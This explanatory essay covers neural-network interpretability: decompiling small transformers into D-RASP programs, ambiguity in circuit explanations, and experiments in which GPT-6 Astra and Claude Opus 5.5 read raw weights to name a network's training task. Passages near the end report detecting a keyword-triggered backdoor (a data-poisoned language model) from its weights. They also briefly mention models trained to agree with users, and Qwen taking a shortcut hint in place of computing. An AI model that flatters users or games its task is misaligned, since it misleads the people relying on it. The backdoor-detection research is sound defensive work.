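The 256 numbers now occur only inside the bracket. Multiplying out the bracket gives a table with one row and one column for each letter. Each entry shows how strongly, for example, a "b" draws on an earlier "a". Position numbers add three more tables of the same kind, for letter with position, position with letter, and position with position. Each table becomes a `select` line in the program.

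One part of the transformer blocks this rearrangement. Before each attention head and MLP, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers $x$ by its own spread $\sigma(x)$:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta$$

The spread differs between inputs, so it can't be folded into a fixed table. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a learned constant, giving $(x-\bar{x})\gamma'+\beta$, and check whether the network still behaves the same. They prove that if it does, there is a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the network, and its lines can be worked out directly from the weights. The assumption has some support, since other researchers have fine-tuned full-size GPT-2 models to work with layer normalisation simplified in this way, with little loss of performance.

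The resulting program is correct but can be extremely long. A network with one layer of four attention heads becomes 56 lines, while one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616. D-RASP needs a separate variable for every route information can take through the network, and each head adds a new route for every existing variable. Four heads turn the original 2 variables into 10, and the MLP doubles that to 20. Every further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of `select` lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. At this stage, the program is hard to understand, like the pages of nested multiplications that an ordinary decompiler would return for a neural network.

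### Cutting the program down

Most of those lines don't matter, at least in the networks that Huang and colleagues could decompile. To find the ones that do, they attach a gate to each connection between parts of the network. Closing a gate replaces whatever passed through it with a constant that is the same for every input. A training procedure then adjusts the gates and constants to close as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original network's. This is a causal test because it removes connections and measures how the answers change. The procedure cuts large groups of connections first and finer ones later, so nobody has to write out all 16 million lines.

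The surviving lines still contain tables of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each table with a simple one from a library, which they call a primitive. One primitive selects positions holding the same token, another selects the position immediately before, and a third treats all positions alike. Others replace MLPs, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a list. Where no primitive works, the method simplifies the numbers as far as it can and leaves a person to interpret the table. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLPs.

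Success depends on match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network. On tasks with long answers, such as sorting, the two must agree at every position. Huang and colleagues count a network as decompiled if some version of the program reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose using common sense. The published program can fall below that threshold because they apply the test before the last simplifications. For one network, which had to solve three majority problems shuffled together, adding primitives lowered match accuracy from 92% to 80%.

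### Finding the most frequent letter

A much better result comes from the network trained to find the most frequent letter. Its program, slightly tidied, is three lines long:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the string is "babcb", with a marker at each end, making seven tokens. The empty brackets in line 1 give every position equal weight, so the line averages the `token` columns for all seven positions. The result, `a1`, holds each token's share, which is 3/7 for "b" and 1/7 for each of the other four tokens. In line 2, `inp==out` makes each letter's score depend only on that letter's share. (A further setting, omitted here, makes the program ignore the markers.) In line 3, softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The letter "b" has the highest score, so it gets the highest probability and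 is the program's answer.

This was the one-layer network whose full translation had 56 lines. The four-layer network had learned the same task, and its 16-million-line translation shrank to essentially the same three lines. On the one-layer network, the final program agreed with the network about 99% of the time and got the right answer almost 100% of the time, so at least some of the disagreements must be strings that the network got wrong. The program is a slightly idealised description of the network, which is fine for someone who wants to know the method but not for someone looking for the network's mistakes. Similarly, a decompiler that fixed security flaws without reporting them would not suit an analyst searching a binary for those flaws.

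For copying a string in which no token repeats, the decompiler automatically produced a program with two steps. First, each position records the token immediately before it. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9, the position holding 6 records 23. Then, after writing 23, the program finds the position that recorded 23 and writes the token it holds, which is 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models, and theorists had predicted that transformers would use it for this task.

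These programs are easier to read than the stripped age counter in one respect, because Huang and colleagues already knew what the rows of `token` stood for. A reader who had the weights without the list of tokens could still see that the first network returns the most frequent symbol, but wouldn't know whether the symbols were letters, products or election candidates.

### Which networks could be decompiled

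Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Only some had learned a method that still worked on the longer inputs. Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. If the networks that generalise really run such programs, those should be the ones a decompiler can handle.

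Huang and colleagues decompiled networks for most of the tasks on which at least one network generalised, and for none of the others. Eleven of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and counting. At least one network generalised on eight of these, and the method decompiled one for each. It failed on the other three, where no network generalised. Those tasks were adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). The networks for another 17 tasks had to learn simple formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, by predicting which symbols could legally come next. Fourteen of these networks generalised, and the method worked on nine of them. It failed on the three that didn't generalise.

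The three algorithmic failures are weaker evidence than they look. The network for binary addition got only half the short problems right, so it may not have contained a good algorithm to find. Comparing networks trained on the same task is more informative. Three networks trained to copy a string backwards were all perfect on short strings. Huang and colleagues could decompile the two that still got over 99% right on the longest strings, but not the third, which got none of those right.

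One possible explanation is that the method had to match erratic behaviour on long inputs, where a network that doesn't generalise may produce almost anything. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that. When they required programs to match only on the shorter inputs, three of the six could be decompiled. On the other three, fixing the layer normalisation still destroyed almost all agreement. Those three had a reliable method for short inputs that D-RASP couldn't capture, and their behaviour alone wouldn't have distinguished them from the networks that could be decompiled.

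The link between generalising and decompiling isn't strict in either direction, though. Decompilation failed on five language networks that generalised perfectly. When Huang and colleagues retrained the algorithmic networks from ten random starting points, at least three could be decompiled despite scoring below 90% accuracy on long inputs.

Huang and colleagues treat the failures as a finding about transformers more than as a fault in the method, since no method can extract a short program from a network that doesn't contain one. That's reasonable, but it's awkward for anyone who wants to inspect networks for safety, because the method works best on networks that have learned the intended rule cleanly, and for those a guess from behaviour would usually have been right. They also don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data is too varied. They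 think it may contain short programs for particular jobs, and the induction heads in real models are some evidence for this.

### Whether a different program would fit as well

A program that matches the network's outputs may still misdescribe how the network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

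They first searched every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two different formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even when activity from a different input was swapped in. They found 159 perfect fits, including some for each formula.

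None of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained had exactly one circuit-based explanation. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't leave a single explanation either, because several were equally simple.

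Some of this ambiguity comes from tests that are too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one containing only B, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But setting A to 0 in the real network changes nothing, because B still carries the input, while setting A to 0 in the A-only circuit makes the output always 0. The B-only circuit fails in the same way when B is set to 0, and only the circuit containing both parts passes. Testing more interventions can therefore rule out explanations that fit the network's ordinary behaviour.

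It isn't clear how serious this ambiguity is in large networks, where nobody can list every explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in pre-trained language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative groups that did the same job were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, which would make the ambiguity fairly harmless. However, its own circuits were not interchangeable.

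Méloux and colleagues also ask whether having several explanations matters. If all of them predict the network's behaviour and let an engineer change it successfully, perhaps any one will do. A C programmer would similarly accept either of two source files that compile to the same binary. But the binary determines which instructions the processor executes, whichever source file an analyst prefers, whereas two formulas for XOR describe the network as computing different intermediate results. Someone who wanted to remove or monitor one of those results would need to know which formula was right.

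Programs at the level of RASP seem to avoid part of the trouble. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent letter, each from a different random starting point. After pruning, these gave seven different circuits but only one program. The circuits differed in details that a D-RASP program leaves out, such as which attention head did the averaging. But programs for the same task can still differ. Ten training runs on copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats produced seven decompilable networks with four different programs. One published program for that task combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable, and another, from a network of the same design, uses only `select` and `aggregate`. Even if one method usually gives the same program, a different method might not produce that program.

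### Whether two networks work in the same way

Networks that behave alike may also work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that all tracked parity with perfect accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Small changes to the training set-up can also produce a different algorithm for modular addition, which one small network did with waves. Researchers call two of these algorithms the "Clock" and the "Pizza", according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

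Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without writing the algorithm down. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal activity into another's. If a variant consistently resembles the network it was made from more than it resembles the other network, the two networks probably work differently. If it's as likely to resemble either, they probably work in the same way. The score runs from 0 for clearly different to 1 for indistinguishable.

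Six RASP programs provided known answers for checking the test. Each decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Each program was turned into a transformer with 100 variants. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs that sorted using different programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one network that sorted and one that counted scored 0.01. The test therefore detected broad similarities in method as well as exact matches.

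Sun and Toneva then turned to real language models completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. However, to make variants of these models, Sun and Toneva relied on the published circuits to tell which parts didn't matter. If other circuits would have explained the models equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the score.

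### What the program shows about the objective

The three-line program describes the network's computation very well, which answers one of the four questions about what a network is for. It also shows most of the training task, because the network learned the task almost perfectly, so what it does is nearly the same as what it was trained to do. It leaves out some facts about the training data, such as the limit of 50 tokens. The program contains no learned goal, since it counts letters and outputs the one with the highest count without comparing possible outcomes.

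The training objective is harder to recover. Huang and colleagues trained the networks for the algorithmic tasks with cross-entropy on the next token, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right token. For the formal languages, the network gave a separate yes-or-no probability for every symbol, and the loss was the same one used to train the spam filter. The last line of a program is a clue to which loss was used, because it contains `softmax` in the first case and `sigmoid` in the second. But these functions only describe how the network produces its answer, and someone could have trained either kind of network with squared error. A reader who infers cross-entropy from `softmax` is relying on what developers usually do, much as a decompiler relies on the names programmers usually choose.

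A perfectly trained network wouldn't settle the question. Take all the emails that look the same to the spam filter, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of them are spam. The filter has to give them all the same probability $p$. With cross-entropy, its average loss on them is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{CE}}}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

With squared error, the loss is $(1-p)^2$ for spam and $p^2$ for real mail, so the average is

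$$L_{\text{SE}}(p) = q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2, \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{SE}}}{dp} = 2(p-q)$$

Both slopes are negative when $p < q$, zero when $p = q$, and positive when $p > q$, so both losses are lowest when the filter outputs the true probability. If 70% of the emails are spam, the averages are as follows.

| Filter's answer | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
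| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) points out that both losses remain proper when there are more than two possible answers, as in predicting the next letter. So if a network is flexible enough to give every input its own best answer, and training reaches that optimum, its answers will be the same under either loss. Looking at the weights doesn't help to rule one out, because any set of weights that is perfect for cross-entropy is also perfect for squared error. (Rewards leave even more room for doubt, since many different rewards favour the same policy.)

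The argument doesn't apply to every objective. Suppose the developer had used the absolute error, which is $1-p$ for spam and $p$ for real mail. The average loss would be $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$, which is linear in $p$ and, with $q = 0.7$, lowest at $p = 1$. A perfect filter trained that way would give these emails a spam probability of 1, and anyone who compared that with the share that were actually spam could tell that the developer had not used a proper scoring rule.

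Real networks are also never perfect, and two losses that agree about the best answer can disagree about which mistakes to fix first. For the spam filter's score $z$, with $y$ again 1 for spam and 0 for real mail, the slope of the loss is

$$p-y \quad \text{for cross-entropy}, \qquad 2(p-y)\,p(1-p) \quad \text{for squared error}$$

If the filter is 99% sure that a real email is spam, the first slope is 0.99 and the second is about 0.02, so cross-entropy pushes roughly fifty times as hard to correct this confident mistake. According to *A Neural Bayesian Estimator for Conditional Probability Densities*, a network trained with this loss first learns to get rid of completely wrong classifications. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) notes that different losses can lead to different patterns of error. If someone stops training early, or the network is too small to get everything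 right, the remaining mistakes may therefore contain evidence of which loss was used. Even two networks that give identical answers could have different weights because training reached those answers by different paths.

Huang and colleagues' method would probably erase such a trace. Match accuracy on the algorithmic tasks depends only on the network's top answer, so a program can pass even if its probabilities are quite different from the network's. The primitives also multiply their tables by 10,000 to make the choices nearly absolute. In the "babcb" example, "b" gets a score of about 4,286 and "a" about 1,429, and softmax turns these into near-certainty for "b", whatever probability the original network gave it. Making the program readable removes the uncertainty and occasional errors that might have distinguished one loss from another. Anyone looking for those would do better with the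 original weights, and would need to know what networks trained with each loss usually look like.

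## Raw weights given to a language model that must name the training task

Huang and colleagues designed a special programming language to decompile their transformers, and they knew beforehand what each one had learned to do. In November 2026, a group at MIT tried something much cruder. They printed a network's weights as text, pasted the text into a prompt, and asked a general-purpose language model what the network's training task had been. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got every answer right on three sets of small networks. (It couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two larger language models had learned to agree with its users.)

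| Networks | Weights in each | Tools allowed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players of simple video games | 17,253 | None | 4 of 4 games |
| Three generators of simple images | 23,824 | None | 3 of 3 shapes |
| Three language models that predict single characters | About 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 languages, with two attempts per model |

### Reading a game off the first layer

The game-playing policies were trained by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) found that the released prompts were identical apart from the weights. Each contained the question "Which game was it trained on?" with no list of options. Astra had to answer in a single reply, without running code, and reported 99% confidence for Breakout.

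The prompt did explain what the inputs meant, however. The network receives five numbers for each cell of the grid, and the prompt labelled them as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. That makes 500 inputs, which feed two layers of 32 units and then five outputs, one for each action:

$$(500\times32+32)+(32\times32+32)+(32\times5+5)=17{,}253$$

About 93% of the numbers, 16,000 in all, connect a labelled input to the first layer. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows how much can be learned from these by using three lines of Python to calculate the overall size of the 32 weights that leave each input, $\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_{32}^2}$. Heatmaps of the results show the agent in Breakout as a horizontal line along the bottom, and the moving objects in Pac-Man in the shape of the maze. According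 to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, the original post explains Astra's answer in much the same way: the agent stays on the bottom row, so it must be a paddle, so the game must be Breakout.

The last step in that chain takes some familiarity with old video games. It also brings in facts that may not be evident in the weights, such as the rule that players score by breaking bricks. A reader who answers "Breakout" identifies the training task but infers the objective from a remembered scoring rule, with a hint from the inputs labelled "reward targets". If a developer had changed the scoring and kept the board the same, that reader would have inferred the wrong objective.

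*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) tested Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the original networks. Both models correctly named the game in 12 of 12 runs. On the image generators, which draw circles, squares or triangles, Astra was right in 9 of 9 runs and Claude in 8 of 9. Shuffling the numbers within each matrix reduced both models to chance, so they had been reading the weights rather than guessing from the prompt's wording or the network's size. The ability is recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks.

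The picture gets into the weights through the training updates. In the spam filter, each step changed a weight by a multiple of its input $x_i$. The first layer of a larger network works in the same way. The weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ changes by

$$w_{ij}\leftarrow w_{ij}-\eta\,\delta_j x_i$$

where $\delta_j$ measures how sensitive the loss is to unit $j$. If no moving object ever enters some cell, the matching $x_i$ is always 0, and its 32 weights keep their small starting values. The first layer therefore contains a rough map of where things were during training. A compiled program has no equivalent, because testing a program on examples doesn't alter its instructions.

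### Games with unfamiliar rules

To test whether Astra could read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, and in another the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shot at it. In the third, the player could move only along the middle row, and the actions "up" and "down" fired at targets above and below. They gave Astra each network three times.

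Astra recovered the layout in every run. For Whac-A-Mole, it found nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game in all three runs. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with a hundredth of the training, had used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six but described the task as a treasure hunt.

The rules were much harder to infer. In this Whac-A-Mole, the player whacks a mole by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing", and Astra took that to be an action the player avoids. In the asteroid game, it described the asteroid's movement almost exactly, but it never noticed that the spaceship fired the hazards and called the game Frogger all three times. It did better in one of the three runs on the shooting game. The agent never leaves its row but has strong weights for "up" and "down", so Astra reasoned that those actions must do something else and suggested shooting,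 with 64% confidence. That run shows that weights can support an inference about an unfamiliar rule, but in the other two runs Astra described the targets as things to catch.

### Atari games without a labelled grid

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained four policies on Atari games, using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as inputs instead of a grid. One byte might hold the ball's horizontal position, but the prompt didn't say which. All four networks had 128 inputs and 18 outputs, so the games couldn't be told apart by network shape. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 each network five times, again with no tools and no list of games. Kundu wrote the marking rules in advance and always allowed "untrained" as an answer.

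Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man. It identified Freeway from the network's outputs, which were strongly biased towards moving up. For Pong and Breakout, Claude first looked for the inputs with unusually large weights and then compared those inputs' index numbers with memory addresses it remembered. The largest weights in the Breakout network come from byte 99, where the game stores the ball's horizontal position.

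A reader can guess what an address means only if they have seen it before, as with the 1900 in a stripped date function. Claude also picked out the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it didn't recall any list of addresses that matched them, and its guesses included Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. It was less confident in its wrong answers, averaging 0.23 on those and 0.71 on right ones.

Kundu also shuffled the order of the hidden units without changing what the networks computed, and Claude was right in 6 of 8 attempts on these copies. This control was nearly trivial because Claude relied on the inputs and outputs, which stayed in their original order.

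### When the shape suggests an answer

Kundu's other policies had learned four standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm, driving a weak car out of a valley, and landing a spacecraft. These problems have different numbers of inputs and actions, so Kundu padded them all to eight inputs and four actions, always setting the spare inputs to zero. This was a mistake, as Kundu acknowledges, because the spacecraft problem, LunarLander, already has those dimensions. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

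For a second round, Kundu chose ten inputs and five actions, which match none of the four problems. They do match a lesser-known benchmark in which several agents interact, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. Excluding the copies with shuffled units, Claude got 7 of 20 right in the first round and 6 of 20 in the second. Five of the seven correct answers in the first round were LunarLander, which Claude would have named anyway.

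Claude sometimes saw evidence against its answer and explained it away. In the pole-balancing network, the padding made two pairs of outputs almost identical. Claude noticed this every time in the first round and decided that the pairs were a spacecraft's side engines. But in the second round, all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs were right, and all 21 that didn't were wrong.

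One of the right answers used a subtle trace of training. Kundu's software had started each layer with orthogonal rows of weights, meaning that multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Training disturbs this orthogonality in the rows for inputs that carry information. The row for an input that is always zero gets no updates, so it stays orthogonal to the other untouched rows. Claude worked out from this that only six inputs were in use and named the jointed arm. This is good evidence that it could use information in the weights beyond the network's shape, although it rarely did.

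Familiar datasets also influenced the answers in Kundu's version of the image test. Claude correctly described the square and triangle generators in four of five attempts each. For the circle generator, all its answers were about handwritten digits, a very common training set for small image networks. In one response, Claude noted that the strongest units "seem to trace a ring of varying size", but still chose digits.

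### Copying heads found, languages missed

For the language test, Kundu trained three small transformers to predict the next character of Python code, English text, or romaji, which is Japanese written in Latin letters. Kundu then removed the first and last parts of each network, which convert between characters and the network's internal numbers, and gave Claude the remaining 7.1 million weights. Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but couldn't run any part of the network on an input.

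One question was which attention heads did copying. These are the induction heads that also appeared in Huang and colleagues' programs. A reader can find them without any text, because the mechanism needs two heads whose matrices fit together. Let $x_i$ be the list of numbers at position $i$. The later head decides how much to draw on position $s$ from the score $x_i^\top M x_s$, where $M$ is the product of its two comparison matrices. Suppose an earlier head has already recorded the previous character at position $s$, by adding $Cx_{s-1}$ to $x_s$. The score then gains an extra term:

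$$x_i^\top MC\,x_{s-1}$$

In an induction head, this term is large when the current character matches the one just before position $s$. The product $MC$ depends only on the weights, so a reader can calculate it and check whether it is larger than expected from random matrices.

Claude used this kind of analysis in all 15 runs, although the prompt hadn't suggested it. To find the right answers, Kundu ran the complete networks on repeated strings of random characters and measured each head's behaviour. Claude's list included the measured copying head in every run. It often listed extra heads, but every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. Claude was less reliable at identifying the earlier heads that record the previous character, and in the Python network it always missed the strongest of these.

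Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it was right only in the five runs on the English network. It estimated that the Python network used about 75 to 100 separate directions to represent its characters, while the other two networks used 26 to 38. The higher number fits code, which uses many brackets and symbols that are rare in ordinary prose. However, Claude argued that the count was "too gradual for source code", and it never considered romanised Japanese.

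Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra, too, did this by writing Python rather than by reading the numbers directly. Maier describes Astra as choosing from three candidates, with confidence between 0.48 and 0.62, whereas Claude had no list. The list could account for much of the difference in their results, but the networks and the readers also differed, and nobody has tested these factors separately.

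The copying heads were easier to identify because they work the same way in any language. Without the first and last parts of the network, a reader can see that some character is repeated, but not which one.

### Numbered outputs and missing names

Image classifiers lose names in a similar way. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained small classifiers of about 125,000 weights on five image datasets and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools. Some had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the standard numbering, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude named the dataset for the first two networks with at least 90% confidence. It also noticed a real pattern in the last layer, where several hidden units push the vehicle outputs one way and the animal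 outputs the other.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still separated these four outputs from the other six. But it concluded that the groups matched the standard order, in which 2, 4, 5 and 7 are bird, deer, dog and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got them all wrong. For example, it mistook the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse.

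This is the network equivalent of a lost variable name. A classifier's outputs are numbered, and a separate list gives their names. If someone reorders the last layer and changes the list to match, the classifier works as before, just as a C program does after a programmer renames `pct_george` to `x`. Claude had the weights without the list, so it used the names that usually go with those positions. The neural decompiler that called a block of memory `buffer` when the programmer had called it `packet` made the same kind of mistake. Both models got the structure right and took the name from their priors. In another session, with the standard numbering, Claude named all ten classes correctly but admitted that the weights "show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which".

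A second network sorted satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude guessed, with 70% confidence, that the images were CIFAR-10 animal photos. It correctly found that a feature responding to dark green favoured output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees". Claude also guessed CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photographs of fast food, though with at most 60% confidence, and it wrote in one response that it had based its choice on how common the dataset was.

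Training loses the names of image classes less completely than compiling loses the names of C variables. The inputs are pixels with labelled colours, so the weights that distinguish a truck from a horse must depend on what trucks and horses look like. A reader who could follow the calculation through every layer might recognise wheels or legs. Ahmed found no sign that Claude did this, and Claude reported reading the outer layers closely and only sampling the middle. Ahmed accepts that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader, so the experiment can't show that the class names are unrecoverable. A much easier way to identify the truck class would be to show the network a photograph of a truck and see which output responds.

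### Marks left by the training process

Claude was often more accurate about how training had gone than about what the data meant. In Kundu's game, control and image tests, it recognised all ten untrained networks. PyTorch, a popular library for building networks, normally starts each weight at a random value between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. If all the weights still fit this pattern, the network has probably had little or no training.

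The same starting rule can provide evidence about the data. Ahmed trained some networks on handwritten Japanese characters in shades of grey, copying each image into the red, green and blue channels. Since the three channels were identical, their weights received identical updates, and any difference between them stayed as it was at the start. Each unit in the first layer looks at three-by-three pixels in three colours, so $n=27$, and two starting weights can differ by at most

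$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{27}}\approx0.385$$

The largest differences in two of these networks were 0.367 and 0.345. Claude concluded that the images were grey, even though the prompt had described them as colour. It then guessed MNIST, a more famous set of handwritten digits. The reasoning about grey images was good but not conclusive, because the lightly trained fast-food networks, whose images were in colour, also stayed just below the limit.

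Weights can even reveal the number of optimiser steps, if there were very few. Ahmed stopped some of the satellite networks after three updates, and Claude inferred that there had been about three. The clue came from batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using a stored average and variance. PyTorch starts each stored variance at 1. After each batch of images, it takes nine-tenths of the old value and adds a tenth of the variance it has just measured. If that measured variance is always $s$, the stored value after $n$ updates is

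$$v_n=0.9^n+(1-0.9^n)\,s$$

Where $s$ is close to zero, three updates leave a stored value of about $0.9^3=0.729$, so several values near 0.729 are a good sign of three updates. After 100 updates, the first term has shrunk to less than 0.00003, so this trace can't be used to count the steps of an ordinary training run. The method also relies on the developer having kept PyTorch's default of 0.1 for the share that each new batch contributes to the stored variance.

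Goworek and colleagues found a trace of unusual training data in larger networks. They trained two language models of 190 million weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with examples that taught it to write gibberish after a keyword. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weights as text, without running code, and succeeded in all 10 runs. It noticed that some tokens that rarely appear in normal text had trained weights in one model but weights that still looked untrained in the other. It mistook these tokens for the keyword, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish, which was drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra never found the real keyword or worked out what it triggered.

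Such traces mostly reveal the training task and procedure, including which inputs occurred, whether the colours differed and how long training lasted. They reveal little about the training objective. For example, three updates with squared error would leave the same mark of 0.729 as three updates with cross-entropy.

### Simulating a network instead of naming its task

A language model can often name a famous dataset from memory, so naming is a poor test of whether it can follow a network's calculations. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) avoided this problem in *Weight Oracles*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to predict what a target network would output for a given input. The targets were transformers of about 2,000 weights, each of which had learned a random rule for assigning tokens to ten classes. Qwen met a different target at every training step, so it couldn't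 succeed by memorising one.

Qwen received the weights through a small trained layer rather than as printed digits. The layer converted each row of a matrix into the kind of internal input Qwen normally gets for a word, and added a marker showing which matrix the row came from. Kabra and colleagues first tested whether Qwen could learn the basic operation in a neural network, multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than chance, for some 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. Without the markers, Qwen never learned the operation.

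Qwen then failed to combine several of these operations. When Kabra and colleagues asked it to work through a whole MLP at once, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. They found that a classifier could reach 45.1% without using the MLP's weights, because a transformer adds the MLP's output to its input, and the input already contains a good hint about the answer. Qwen had learned to use this hint instead of doing the calculation.

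Kabra and colleagues solved the problem by dividing the work between Qwen and ordinary code. For each run of the target, Qwen runs five times, once for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and the code does the steps in between. Qwen's predictions were then 99.0% accurate on transformers it hadn't seen in training. This is much stronger evidence of reading a computation than a correct answer of "Breakout" would be, but Qwen needed special training and a program to organise the steps, and Claude and Astra had neither in the game tests.

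Anyone who has the weights can get the target's output by running it, so simulation is mainly useful as a step towards other tasks. Kabra and colleagues hoped it would help with finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger. They trained a second version of Qwen to answer questions about unusual patterns in weights, and tested it on backdoored networks, a type absent from its training data. Learning to simulate networks first did not improve its overall score, which was 0.81 when its weight-reading layers started from scratch and 0.73 when they started from the simulator, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

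### Comparing the studies

The original game result is unlikely to be luck. Even a reader who knew the four possible games and guessed at random would get all four right only once in 256 tries. The three correct shapes could more easily be luck, since random guessing would get them all right once in 27 tries. The six correct language answers came from three networks, so they are not six independent successes.

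A few correct answers can give a misleading impression of reliability. Willison ran Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough for a laptop, on three of the game networks and got a right answer for each. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times on the four networks, and it was right 50 times (38%). With shuffled weights, it was right in 17 of 116 runs (15%), so it was getting some information from the real weights.

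The set-up also affects the results, even with the same reader. Claude Opus 5.5 named 12 of 12 games when the inputs formed a labelled grid and 14 of 20 when they were bytes of memory. It named 8 of 9 shapes for the original image generators but only 9 of 15 for Kundu's, although Kundu's networks predicted the finished picture directly, which should have made their output layers easier to read. Kundu trained only one network for each game, so the 20 attempts measure Claude's consistency on those four networks more than its ability to recognise Atari games in general. Ahmed ran most tests only once, including the renumbered one, and the question in that test invited Claude to name a well-known dataset. Both studies found that Claude relied on familiar answers, which makes the finding more credible than one study would, but both used the same language model.

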